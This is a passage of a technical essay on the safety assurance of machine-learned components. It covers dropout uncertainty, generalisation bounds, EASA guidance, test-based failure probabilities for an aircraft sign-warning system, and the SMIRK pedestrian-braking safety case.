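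The fault-log model shows how this signal can fail. Suppose the correct answer for every fault code is 1, with p = 0.5, 10,000 entries and the same weight decay as before, so that nλ = 10. Solving the model as before, but with dropout and weight decay together, gives a code that appears k times the weight

w = k/(k/p + nλ)

With dropout still on, the model outputs w/p with probability p and zero otherwise. The average output is therefore w, and the variance is w²(1 − p)/p. The last column of the table shows the variance from an exact Bayesian calculation without dropout, 1/(k + nλ), assuming that each reading has a variance of 1.

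| Times seen | Average answer | Variance from dropout | Variance from the Bayesian calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

Dropout ranks the faults by uncertainty in exactly the wrong order. Its uncertainty is highest for the stuck valve, which appears in the log 5,000 times, and zero for the cracked seal, which never appears there. With p = 0.5, the standard deviation always equals the average answer, so it adds no information. An alarm triggered by high variance would go off for stuck valves but miss cracked seals.

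The first row also illustrates an objection that Osband raised in 2016. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data should shrink as data accumulate, but with a fixed dropout rate the variance may not shrink. Here it approaches p(1 − p) = 0.25 however many valve failures the engineers record. A different dropout rate would change the variances, but common codes would still have the highest variance and unseen codes would still have none.

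This is a linear case in which dropout acts on the input features. In a deep network, an unfamiliar input still activates some units, and removing a few of them can change the answer. The variance is therefore usually above zero and may well be higher than for familiar inputs, which is why the method can be useful in practice. But nothing in training ensures that the variance will be high for unfamiliar inputs, and all the thinned networks may give the same wrong answer.

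In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty, including dropout. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that study's finding that calibration becomes substantially worse under distribution shift. A well-calibrated network is right about 70% of the time when, for example, it gives its answer a probability of 70%. Caution is needed under shift because users of a badly calibrated system may trust it most when it is wrong.

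Other methods can improve calibration on corrupted images. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the average calibration error of ordinary networks rose from 5.7% on clean images to 23.0% on corrupted ones. With AugMix, it rose only from 3.6% to 8.5%. Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, also stayed well calibrated on ImageNet-C. However, these tests used the original 15 corruptions. AugMix kept only part of its accuracy gain on corruptions unlike these, and its calibration might suffer there too.

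Weight decay can also interfere with the disagreement that serves as an ensemble's warning signal. Suppose the plant's engineers train several copies of the fault-log model from different random starting weights, without weight decay or dropout. The copies' predictions will agree about valves but differ about the cracked seal, because each copy keeps its own starting weight for the seal. With weight decay and enough training, those weights all shrink to zero, and every copy predicts that a cracked seal is harmless.

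## An aircraft warning system: from test error to a failure probability

Aircraft designers have to show that dangerous failures are rare enough, usually by giving a probability per flight or per flight hour. For a neural network, they have a test error, the share of test images it gets wrong, and they need an argument that gets from this to a failure probability. The example in this section is a camera system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a no-entry sign. The first part of the argument is a mathematical limit on how far the error on new images can exceed the measured error. The second part converts the error per image into a probability of missing a sign.

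### A bound for a finished network

Suppose a network's weights are final and we test it on n new examples, counting each answer as right or wrong. Let R̂ be the share it gets wrong, and R the share it would get wrong on an endless supply of examples from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the two differ by more than ε:

P(|R − R̂| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

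If we accept a chance δ of being misled, we can solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 test examples and δ = 5%, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. As usual for a test score, the examples must be independent, come from the operating distribution, and not have been used to choose the network. The formula doesn't depend on the network, so networks trained with and without dropout get the same margin from the same number of tests.

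The inequality doesn't hold for the training error, because the training procedure picked the weights that made this error small. One remedy is a bound that covers every network the procedure could have picked. If there are M of them, the chance that at least one has a misleading error is at most M times the chance for a single network, which gives

ε = √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

Computers store weights with limited precision, so M is finite but enormous. A network with 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. For 50,000 training images, the formula then allows a gap of about 1,900 percentage points. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it allows an error of 100% or more, since every network satisfies such a bound.

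Many of these settings give the same answers, so counting them all is wasteful. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a finer measure of a model family's capacity, now called the VC dimension. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into two categories in every possible way. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives this version of the resulting bound on the generalisation gap:

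gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where d is the VC dimension. For d = 100,000, which is small for a neural network, and 1.2 million training images, the bound is about 51 percentage points. Bringing it down to 1.2 points, a margin that comes up again in the aircraft example, would take more than 8 billion images.

This theory also offered an explanation of why regularisers work. If weight decay or dropout rules out most of the functions a network could otherwise learn, it lowers the network's capacity and tightens the bound.

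### Networks that learn random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that explanation in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained the usual networks on the relabelled images. A small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1.65 million weights, learned all 50,000 random labels. It classified about 10% of the test images correctly, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories.

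Regularisation did little to prevent this. The same network still learned all the random labels with weight decay, and more than 99% of them with random cropping. A small version of AlexNet, however, failed to converge with weight decay. On ImageNet with random labels, a larger Inception network fitted about 95% of the training images without regularisers and about 91% with dropout and weight decay.

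A bound based on capacity must hold for every function in the family and every source of data. The network that learned random labels had a training error of zero and an expected error of 90%, so any valid bound for that family and 50,000 images must allow a gap of 90 points. The bound stays the same when the labels are correct, because it depends only on the family and the number of images. The VC formula gives a similar result for questions with two possible answers. A family that can fit any labels on n examples has a VC dimension of at least n. Setting d = n gives a bound of about 83 points, even though random guessing would be wrong only 50% of the time.

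With the correct labels, the regularisers improved test accuracy. The small Inception network reached 85.8% with neither cropping nor weight decay, and 89.1% with both. On ImageNet, augmentation, dropout and weight decay together raised the larger network's accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%. The regularisers did not do this by making the networks unable to memorise. The experiment doesn't show how they did it, or how much a network memorises when the labels are correct.

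### Bounds that depend on what the network learned

Later researchers replied with bounds that depend on the network that training produced. If we fix a code for describing networks before seeing the data, and the trained network needs only K bits in that code, we can replace ln M in the earlier formula with K ln 2. This works because there are few short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit the training data well by luck alone.

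For example, a network that can be described in 10,000 bits after training on 50,000 images has a gap of at most 26 points. If a network has learned 50,000 random labels in ten categories, its description must contain those labels, which takes about 166,000 bits and gives a bound of 107 points. Unlike a bound on capacity, this kind of bound can therefore distinguish learning from memorising.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used a related idea in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data*. They added random noise to the weights and measured how much the network tolerated, since a weight that tolerates noise can be written with fewer digits. For networks that sorted images of handwritten numerals into two groups, the bound on the error was about 16% to 22%, and the measured error was about 3%. With random labels,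 which no network can predict better than chance on new examples, the bound rose above 100%.

Low limits on error were harder to prove for larger image sets. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) compressed an ImageNet classifier and proved that its error was below 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) lowered the limit to 93.5%, and to 40.9% when they used part of the training data to decide which networks should have short descriptions. Using training data in this way gave a limit of 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

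These results counter the theoretical objection that no bound could distinguish a network that generalises from one that memorises. For a safety assessment, a separate test set is still far better. With 10,000 test images and Dziugaite and Roy's test error of 3%, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the true error below 4.4%, compared with 16% or more from their own bound. Both bounds apply only to the average error, not to the error on rare groups.

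### What European guidance asks of bounds

In its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, EASA asks companies seeking approval for a learned component to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" and then check them on the test set. The agency says this guidance is not yet definitive.

EASA acknowledges the difficulty with large networks. Its earlier joint report with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, found that such bounds are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data. Until sharper bounds exist, applicants can use a large test set to obtain bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity. This amounts to applying Hoeffding's inequality, or a similar one, to the finished network.

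In the safety assessment, engineers choose an error measure that reflects the hazard, add the bound on the generalisation gap as a margin, and convert the result into a probability for each way the component can fail. They then work out how later processing changes these probabilities. EASA warns that the errors are "quantities on average" and that the assessment should account for this. It also suggests looking for the operating conditions in which errors are high and finding ways to limit the harm there. This is similar to measuring worst-group accuracy, though it sets no minimum accuracy for each condition.

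EASA considers regularisation a typical way to avoid overfitting when choosing and training a model. The evidence for the safety assessment comes from tests of the finished network, so a developer who chose the wrong dropout rate would find out from the test results.

In a second joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) say that using any such guarantee requires the system's inputs in operation to fit the distribution identified during development. They therefore discuss monitors that detect inputs outside that distribution while the system is running. They also warn that testing several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless the developers control the process carefully.

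The rules are still changing. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The third issue, on which the agency invited comments until 12 August, extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to operations with little or no human involvement. Under the second issue, the agency will not at first accept learned components that need either of the two highest levels of development assurance for airborne systems, which apply where a failure would be most severe. In a footnote, the agency acknowledges that relating the idea of probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

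### From a safety objective to an error per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how test error could be translated into a failure probability for one aircraft system. A camera at the front of the aircraft films the way ahead during taxiing, and a neural network checks each image for no-entry signs. If the network finds a sign in enough images, the system warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning.

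For conventional software, engineers don't normally calculate a failure probability. They follow a stricter development process when a failure would do more harm. Pai argues that a learned component can have a failure probability as well, and defines it as

P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · P(x)

where P(x) is the probability of input x, and 1(x) is 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. The network always gives the same answer to the same input, so all the randomness comes from the inputs. Pai proves that this failure probability is the same thing as the expected error. It therefore changes with the operating distribution, just as the error of the fracture classifier did.

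The derivation starts with the harm a failure could do. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the warning is an extra layer of protection, so its failure counts as minor. The permitted probability of such a failure is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, or 4 in 1,000 over an average flight of four hours.

The next step is to divide this allowance among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the hazard. Pai keeps the figures from an earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues, which allowed the learned component a 4 in 10,000 chance per flight of missing a sign. An aircraft passes two no-entry signs per flight on average, so the target becomes 2 in 10,000. Pai states this target per flight, but the halving makes it, in effect, the permitted chance of missing any given sign.

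The network has 12 images in which to find a sign. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. The system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, so the images are roughly a tenth of a second apart.

Pai has the system confirm a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images. Confirmation therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If q is the chance of missing it in one image, and misses in different images are independent, then

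P(no confirmation) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) qⁱ(1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For q = 0.1 this gives about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the permitted chance. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 at q = 0.124. Pai therefore requires that the network miss at most 10% of test images, and that its expected error be no more than 12.4%.

The threshold of 6 is a design choice. With a threshold of 5 detections, the network could miss about 17% of images and still meet the target under this formula, but with 7 it could miss only about 8%. A lower threshold also makes false warnings more likely. Pai leaves false warnings for later work and says that the requirements are too optimistic without accounting for them. The allowed miss rate also depends on the formula. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different one, which allowed the network to miss 19% of images with a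 threshold of 5. By Pai's formula, that system would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

One of the derived requirements is harder to defend. Pai also limits the share of missed images within a single set of 12 to 18.7%, which is the average for q = 0.1 plus one standard deviation. This allows at most two misses per set. A network that missed 10% of images independently would miss three or more in about 11% of sets, so it would break this requirement even though it comfortably met the main target.

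Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to connect the test error to the expected error. The tolerance is half the difference between 12.4% and 10%, or 1.2 percentage points, and the accepted chance of being misled is 1 in 1,000. Meeting both requirements takes 26,393 independent images. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic and that other formulas require fewer images. A normal approximation would require about 6,800.

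The derivation also assumes that the camera works properly, that nothing in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign, and that the mix of inputs stays stable. Pai does not yet deal with disturbed images, but proposes to count errors on them as part of the same 12.4%. That would be stricter than the approach of most image-recognition research, which reports robustness separately.

### What independence does

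The step from 10% to 5 in 100,000 assumes that misses are independent. But if a low sun behind the sign makes the network miss one image, the sun will still be there a tenth of a second later and could make it miss the next. In the extreme case, the network misses either all 12 images of a sign or none. A miss rate of 10% per image then means that the system fails on 1 sign in 10, 500 times the target. To meet the target in this case, the network could miss at most 2 images in 10,000.

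Suppose, in a less extreme and more realistic case, that 1% of signs have the sun behind them and the network misses 90% of the images of those signs. It misses 9.2% of the images of the other signs, so the overall rate is again 10%. Suppose also that misses are independent within each kind of sign. The system then fails to confirm nearly all the signs with the sun behind them but confirms almost all the others, so it fails on about 1 sign in 100.

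| Which images the network misses (10% in every case) | Chance of not confirming a sign |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.005% |
| 90% on 1 sign in 100, 9.2% on the rest | 1.0% |
| All 12 images or none | 10% |
| Exactly 7 images or none | 17% |
| Permitted chance | 0.02% |

The last of these cases is the worst possible. The network misses 1.2 images per sign on average, and a failure takes at least 7 misses, so at most 1.2 ÷ 7, or about 17%, of signs can fail.

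In the second case, the correlation between misses in two images of the same sign is about 0.07, where 1 would mean that they always occur together. Even this weak correlation makes failure about 200 times as likely as it would be if the misses were independent.

This also affects how much a better regulariser helps. Suppose new augmentation lowers the miss rate from 10% to 8%. If misses are independent, the chance of failing to confirm a sign falls by more than three quarters. But if the whole improvement comes from ordinary signs, and the network still misses 90% of the images with the sun behind the sign, the system still fails on about 1 sign in 100. Augmentation that imitates glare could help much more, even if it lowered the average miss rate by less.

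Pai recognises that successive images are not independent, but argues that the derived requirements are still valid because they meet the safety objective by construction and because their purpose is to specify what the network must do. Pai says that engineers verifying the system must use real, correlated images and check all the requirements, including the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to set a design target. But it means that the per-image requirement does little to support the final safety claim. A network can meet it and still fail on 1 sign in 10, as the table shows. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best and the worst behaviour, and that the requirements are therefore the "tolerable worst-case". But correlated misses at the same average rate can do much more harm, so independent misses are not the worst case.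 The claim about missed signs therefore has to rest on tests with whole sequences of images.

The same problem arises if designers add a second network as a backup. If two networks each miss 2 signs in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same sign only 4 times in 100 million. EASA asks applicants who rely on duplicated components to check that their errors are uncorrelated, but the errors will probably often be correlated. In the cropping experiments described earlier, six different networks all had trouble with the same classes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in ordinary software. They tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

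### Trials without a failure

Testing whole sequences avoids any assumption about the images within them. One trial is now one approach to a sign, with all 12 images, and the result is either a warning or a failure. If the chance of failure is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

We want to rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence. That means doing so many trials that a system this bad would get through them without a failure no more than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, and so

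n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For p = 2 in 10,000, it requires about 15,000 approaches without a failure, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. One failure would raise the number to about 24,000, and two failures to about 31,000.

We also can't count the 180,000 images in these approaches as 180,000 trials, because Pai's calculation requires the images to be independent too. The safest way to ensure that is to take only one image from each approach. At Pai's chosen confidence level, the cautious formula then needs about 26,000 approaches to check the error per image, while checking the missed signs directly needs about 35,000 approaches without a failure. The per-image test therefore needs only slightly fewer approaches, and it doesn't show whether misses are correlated.

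Even a good system may not pass. If the true failure rate is 5 in 100,000, as in the calculation with independent misses, a test of 15,000 approaches will include at least one failure more than half the time. Designers who want a system to pass reliably have to make it much better than the target or plan for more trials.

Engineers also can't keep testing new versions until one passes. Suppose they train 20 networks with different strengths of weight decay, and each has a true failure rate of exactly 2 in 10,000. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 15,000 trials without a failure. If every network gets its own set of trials, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the engineers present only a network that passed, they will seem to have shown with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the target, when it isn't. EASA warns that going back to improve a model after the final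 test may make a new test set necessary.

The approaches may not be independent either. An aircraft that passes the same sign at the same airport every morning is repeating much the same test. Fifteen thousand summer approaches at three airports give little evidence about winter or other airports, and none about situations that never arose.

### Why altered copies do not count as trials

Recording 15,000 approaches is expensive, but data augmentation can't turn 150 recordings into 15,000 independent tests. If engineers made 100 versions of each recording, with different brightness, blur and rain, the network would probably get the same result on many of the copies as on the original, either finding the sign or missing it. The copies would also share everything that the software didn't change, such as the sign, its position and the buildings behind it.

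In the extreme case, every copy gives the same result as its original, so the 15,000 runs contain only 150 independent trials. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/150, or 2%, which is 100 times the permitted rate. In practice the copies add some information, but we cannot determine how much from their number alone.

Training with augmentation makes the problem worse. A network that has learned to give the same answer to bright and dark versions of an image will tend to do so in the test. Passing the test on the darker copy then shows that the training worked for changes in brightness, but gives much less evidence about how the network will handle a different sign at a different airport.

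The engineers also choose how often each condition appears among the copies. If they add artificial rain to half of them, the share of failures among all the copies estimates the failure rate in a world where it rains half the time and real rain looks like the artificial rain. They can correct for this, but only if they show how common each condition is in use and that the artificial rain is realistic.

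Altered copies are still useful for finding faults, even when they can't support an estimate of the failure rate. If a little blur makes the system miss a sign, engineers can correct that weakness before anyone relies on the system. EASA recommends that the test set ideally contain real data, with artificial data added where appropriate, for example to cover conditions at the edge of what the aircraft can safely do.

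### How far testing can go

Pai's target is achievable because a failure of the warning counts as minor, so a higher failure rate is permitted. Halving the permitted rate doubles the number of trials required. For the most severe failures of large aircraft, the usual limit is about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and a change to the software would normally mean restarting the test.

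Two papers from 1993 examined what this means for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take over a century to produce the first failure. They concluded that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level.

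Butler and Finelli also considered whether using several independently written programs could avoid this problem. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours could together fail only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but testing that assumption at such low rates would take as long as testing the combined system directly. The backup network in the aircraft example has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Showing that both networks miss the same sign no more than 4 times in 100 million would take about 75 million approaches without a joint failure.

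Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone should believe about a system's future after seeing it run without a failure. If the person starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

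t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without a failure therefore has only a one-half chance of running as long again without one. After 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, the chance of another 15,000 without one would be about 50%. Someone who is nearly certain of a billion further hours without failure after a few thousand hours of testing must have been nearly certain before the tests began. Littlewood and Strigini examined other grounds for such confidence, including a careful development process and experience with similar systems, and found none strong enough to support a figure as low as one in a billion.

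For conventional software, mathematical proof can establish more than testing can, if the engineers can write down exactly what the program should do. A proof for the sign detector would need a precise definition of which images contain a no-entry sign, and engineers train a network largely because they don't have one. EASA expects formal methods to become useful for checking robustness, but notes that for now they seem limited to local evaluations, such as whether small changes to a given image can alter the answer.

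Having a pilot makes the modest target acceptable and lets designers gather more evidence in service. A hundred aircraft with four flights a day would pass 15,000 signs in less than three weeks. The system can't record the signs it misses, because it hasn't detected them, so someone would have to compare its warnings with the aircraft's position and a map of the airport's signs. EASA asks applicants to decide before approval which data they will record and what results would show that an assumption no longer holds. If designers later let the system brake without the pilot, the permitted failure rate might fall, and the same flight records would then support a much smaller part of the claim.

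## A pedestrian emergency brake: arguing about situations not yet seen

The aircraft trials can support a failure rate only for signs, weather and airports like those in the tests. A car on a public road meets many more kinds of situation, so its developers also have to argue about situations that no test included. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of an emergency brake, with its requirements, data and test results, so that others could examine it.

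SMIRK brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Radar detects objects ahead. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image looks unfamiliar, and a few rules check that the detection makes physical sense. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

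### The claim and its conditions

SMIRK has to brake if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. This requirement covers two hazards that can be fatal. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, though the driver can still brake, or it may brake when no pedestrian is in the way ("ghost braking"), which the driver can do almost nothing to counteract. The safety case therefore claims that, under certain operating conditions, the learned component finds pedestrians and rejects other objects.

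The claim covers very narrow conditions that exclude most of what makes driving difficult. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, Borg and colleagues followed a method, AMLAS from the University of York, that required 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

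The data had to be relevant to these conditions, complete, balanced and accurately labelled. To be complete, for example, they had to show every type of pedestrian in the simulator's catalogue from all angles, at distances of 10 to 100 metres, and sometimes partly hidden. The team ran each of eight pedestrian figures through the same 616 scenarios. The catalogue has no girls or female road workers, so the tests could not include them.

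The network trained on three of the figures, two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes. Engineers who had not helped develop it tested it on three others: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. This is a harder test than using randomly held-back images of the same figures. But the roughly 209,000 test images show only three figures, so they are much better evidence about angles and distances than about how the network handles people in general.

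### Results for a woman, a child and a road worker

These are the numbers of test images in which SMIRK missed the pedestrian:

| Test images | Total | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Any pedestrian at the edge of the picture | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

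The child was more than 80 metres away in nearly all the images where the network missed him, and the requirements don't apply at that distance. The road worker is a more serious problem. The network found him almost every time, but the check then rejected about 2,500 of those detections, all within 50 metres of the car. His work clothes probably look too different from what the three training figures wore.

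Borg and colleagues compared the overall results with limits they had set in advance:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The system would have failed the requirement on false detections without the check. With it, the system meets all three limits if we allow more than one miss in 3% of sequences, as the tables of results do, but not if we allow this in only 1%, as the list of requirements does.

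The average also hides a failure on the road worker. Borg and colleagues showed separately that the system met the limits on images of the child, which they described as the most troublesome group. They don't give the miss rate for the road worker within 50 metres, but we can estimate it. Every figure went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the 92,000 images at that distance. The woman and the child account for at most 336 of the 2,927 misses there, which leaves about 2,600 for him. His miss rate is therefore more than 8%, above the limit of 7%. Near roadworks, where most people on foot may be road workers, the overall rate could exceed the limit too.

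The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. Such a test could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular conditions combine. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios, four of which included the road worker, but in two the pedestrian was already too close for the car to avoid a collision. It also passed slightly altered versions of the 25 scenarios. By the rule of three, even 50 independent successes would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and the altered versions are not independent of the originals.

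### How the check for unfamiliar inputs works

The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. With x as the original pixel values and x′ as the rebuilt ones, SMIRK rejects a detection if

(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² > 0.004

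where n is the number of pixel values. The team chose this threshold using images of cylinders. In the final tests, the check also rejected every cube and pyramid that the network had mistaken for a pedestrian.

Those tests show that the check works for simple geometric shapes, but not how it would handle a deer or a road sign. A low rebuilding error means only that the pixels resemble the training images closely enough for the autoencoder to reproduce them, so the network's answer could still be wrong. Variance from dropout may also be low for an unfamiliar input, so it can fail as a warning signal too.

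The result also depends on which part of the image the autoencoder receives. When Borg and colleagues gave it the whole image, it could detect large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but not a cone on the road, because the background outweighed the object. So they gave it only the area around each detected pedestrian. It still could not reliably tell cylinders from people at distances under 10 metres, so they switched it off at that range.

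The check runs only after the network has found a pedestrian. It can cancel braking but never start it, so it reduces ghost braking but also makes the system miss more pedestrians. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. This choice follows from the analysis of the two hazards, in which a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for a sudden stop. A driverless car would need a different response to unfamiliar inputs.

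### What training choices are evidence for

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces failures through a chain of causes. For example, a gap in the training data leaves the model with a weakness. Certain inputs trigger the weakness and produce an error, which becomes a failure of the system if no later step corrects it. The road worker case is unusual because the later step introduced the error.

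Burton distinguishes four kinds of evidence: measured failure rates, tests of particular weaknesses, measures that catch errors during operation, and measures taken during design. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout are design measures. They may remove the cause of a weakness, but only measured failure rates and tests of that weakness can show whether they did.

In the SMIRK safety case, such choices would come under the claim that the developers selected suitable settings for the model. The evidence is a development log, which shows that the team started from random weights, made ten passes through the training data and mostly kept the default settings of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. Augmentation, weight decay and dropout do not appear in the log. If the default settings included any of them, the safety case contains no separate argument for them.

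Suppose the team had trained the network with artificial fog. A log entry would be evidence that they had considered fog, and perhaps that they had worked carefully. To show that the network copes with fog, they would need to test it on realistic foggy images. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that augmentation can itself create a mismatch between the training data and conditions on the road if the altered images are not representative.

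Augmentation is also least useful for situations that nobody has thought of. Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector lists adversarial training as the design measure against sensitivity to small changes in the image. For false detections caused by distribution shift, it lists no design measure, only the detection of unfamiliar inputs during operation.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

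ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing is broken, for example because a camera system doesn't recognise a pedestrian. It divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A pedestrian at the edge of SMIRK's picture is a known scenario that can be hazardous. A person in a costume might be an unknown scenario, and nobody can say whether it is hazardous until someone thinks of it or encounters it.

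Developers test whether the system behaves acceptably in known hazardous scenarios, and change it if it doesn't. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, treat any they find as known, and then estimate how likely the system is to meet others they haven't found. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard requires developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in use for new risks. Burton adds that developers must set quantitative criteria for what is acceptable.

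Borg and colleagues followed a draft of this standard, but they give no figure for residual risk in their safety case. They argue that SMIRK meets its requirements under the stated conditions, and list known weaknesses such as partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the unreliable check at close range. The list doesn't include the road worker, and people sitting or lying on the road are outside the requirements altogether. They also acknowledge that their simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, and that nothing appears unless their scripts add it. Such a simulator can't show how often situations they hadn't thought of would occur on a real road.

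In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which builds on ISO 21448 and deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. ISO normally reviews such specifications within three years and then decides whether to extend, replace or withdraw them.

Abrecht and colleagues, who work for the car supplier Bosch, explain that unknown scenarios can make up a large part of the risk because many different rare events happen on roads. Together these events can be too common to ignore, and some have severe consequences. Collecting more data makes some of them known, but developers still need an argument that the remaining unknowns contribute little to the risk.

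### Estimating how much is still unseen

One part of that argument can be a number. I. J. Good published a method in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how often the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. If N records contain f₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the estimate is

P(next encounter is of a new kind) ≈ f₁/N

If 120 kinds of encounter appear exactly once in 10,000 records, the next encounter has about a 1.2% chance of being a new kind.

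To see why this works, imagine taking one record out at random. In 120 cases out of 10,000, none of the remaining records would be of the same kind, so that encounter would have been new to us. We can also derive it from the frequencies. Suppose kind k makes up a share pₖ of all encounters. After N independent records, the expected share of encounters that belong to unseen kinds is

Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ

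and the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is

Σₖ N pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹

Dividing this number by N gives the expected unseen share after N − 1 records, which is practically the same as after N. This doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist. If another 40 kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would put the estimate's 95% margin of error at about 0.3 percentage points either way.

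In Feldman's long-tailed example, about 17% of training examples were each the only one from their subpopulation. By the same estimate, the next example would come from an unseen subpopulation about 17% of the time.

The most important assumption is that the world stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many older data sets. Nobody could have predicted them by counting encounters from before their introduction. As in the aircraft trials, the records must also be independent and come from the operating distribution.

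The definition of a kind must stay fixed too. If we sort encounters only into pedestrians, vehicles and everything else, every kind will appear many times and the estimate will be zero. If we also record the exact clothing, light and position, nearly every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. The engineers have to choose a level of detail at which encounters of the same kind are about equally dangerous. Whoever sorts the records must also recognise new kinds. If a perception system labels scooter riders as pedestrians, they will not be counted as a separate kind.

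Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) instead define the kinds mathematically in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. For an obstacle detector on driverless freight trains, they divide the possible images into classes according to how the network processes them, and use statistical tests across these classes to estimate the remaining chance of error. This removes some human judgement from the definition. But the hazard rate they calculate for the whole detector, under one per 10 million hours, also depends on the assumption that several channels fail independently, which the aircraft example showed to be fragile.

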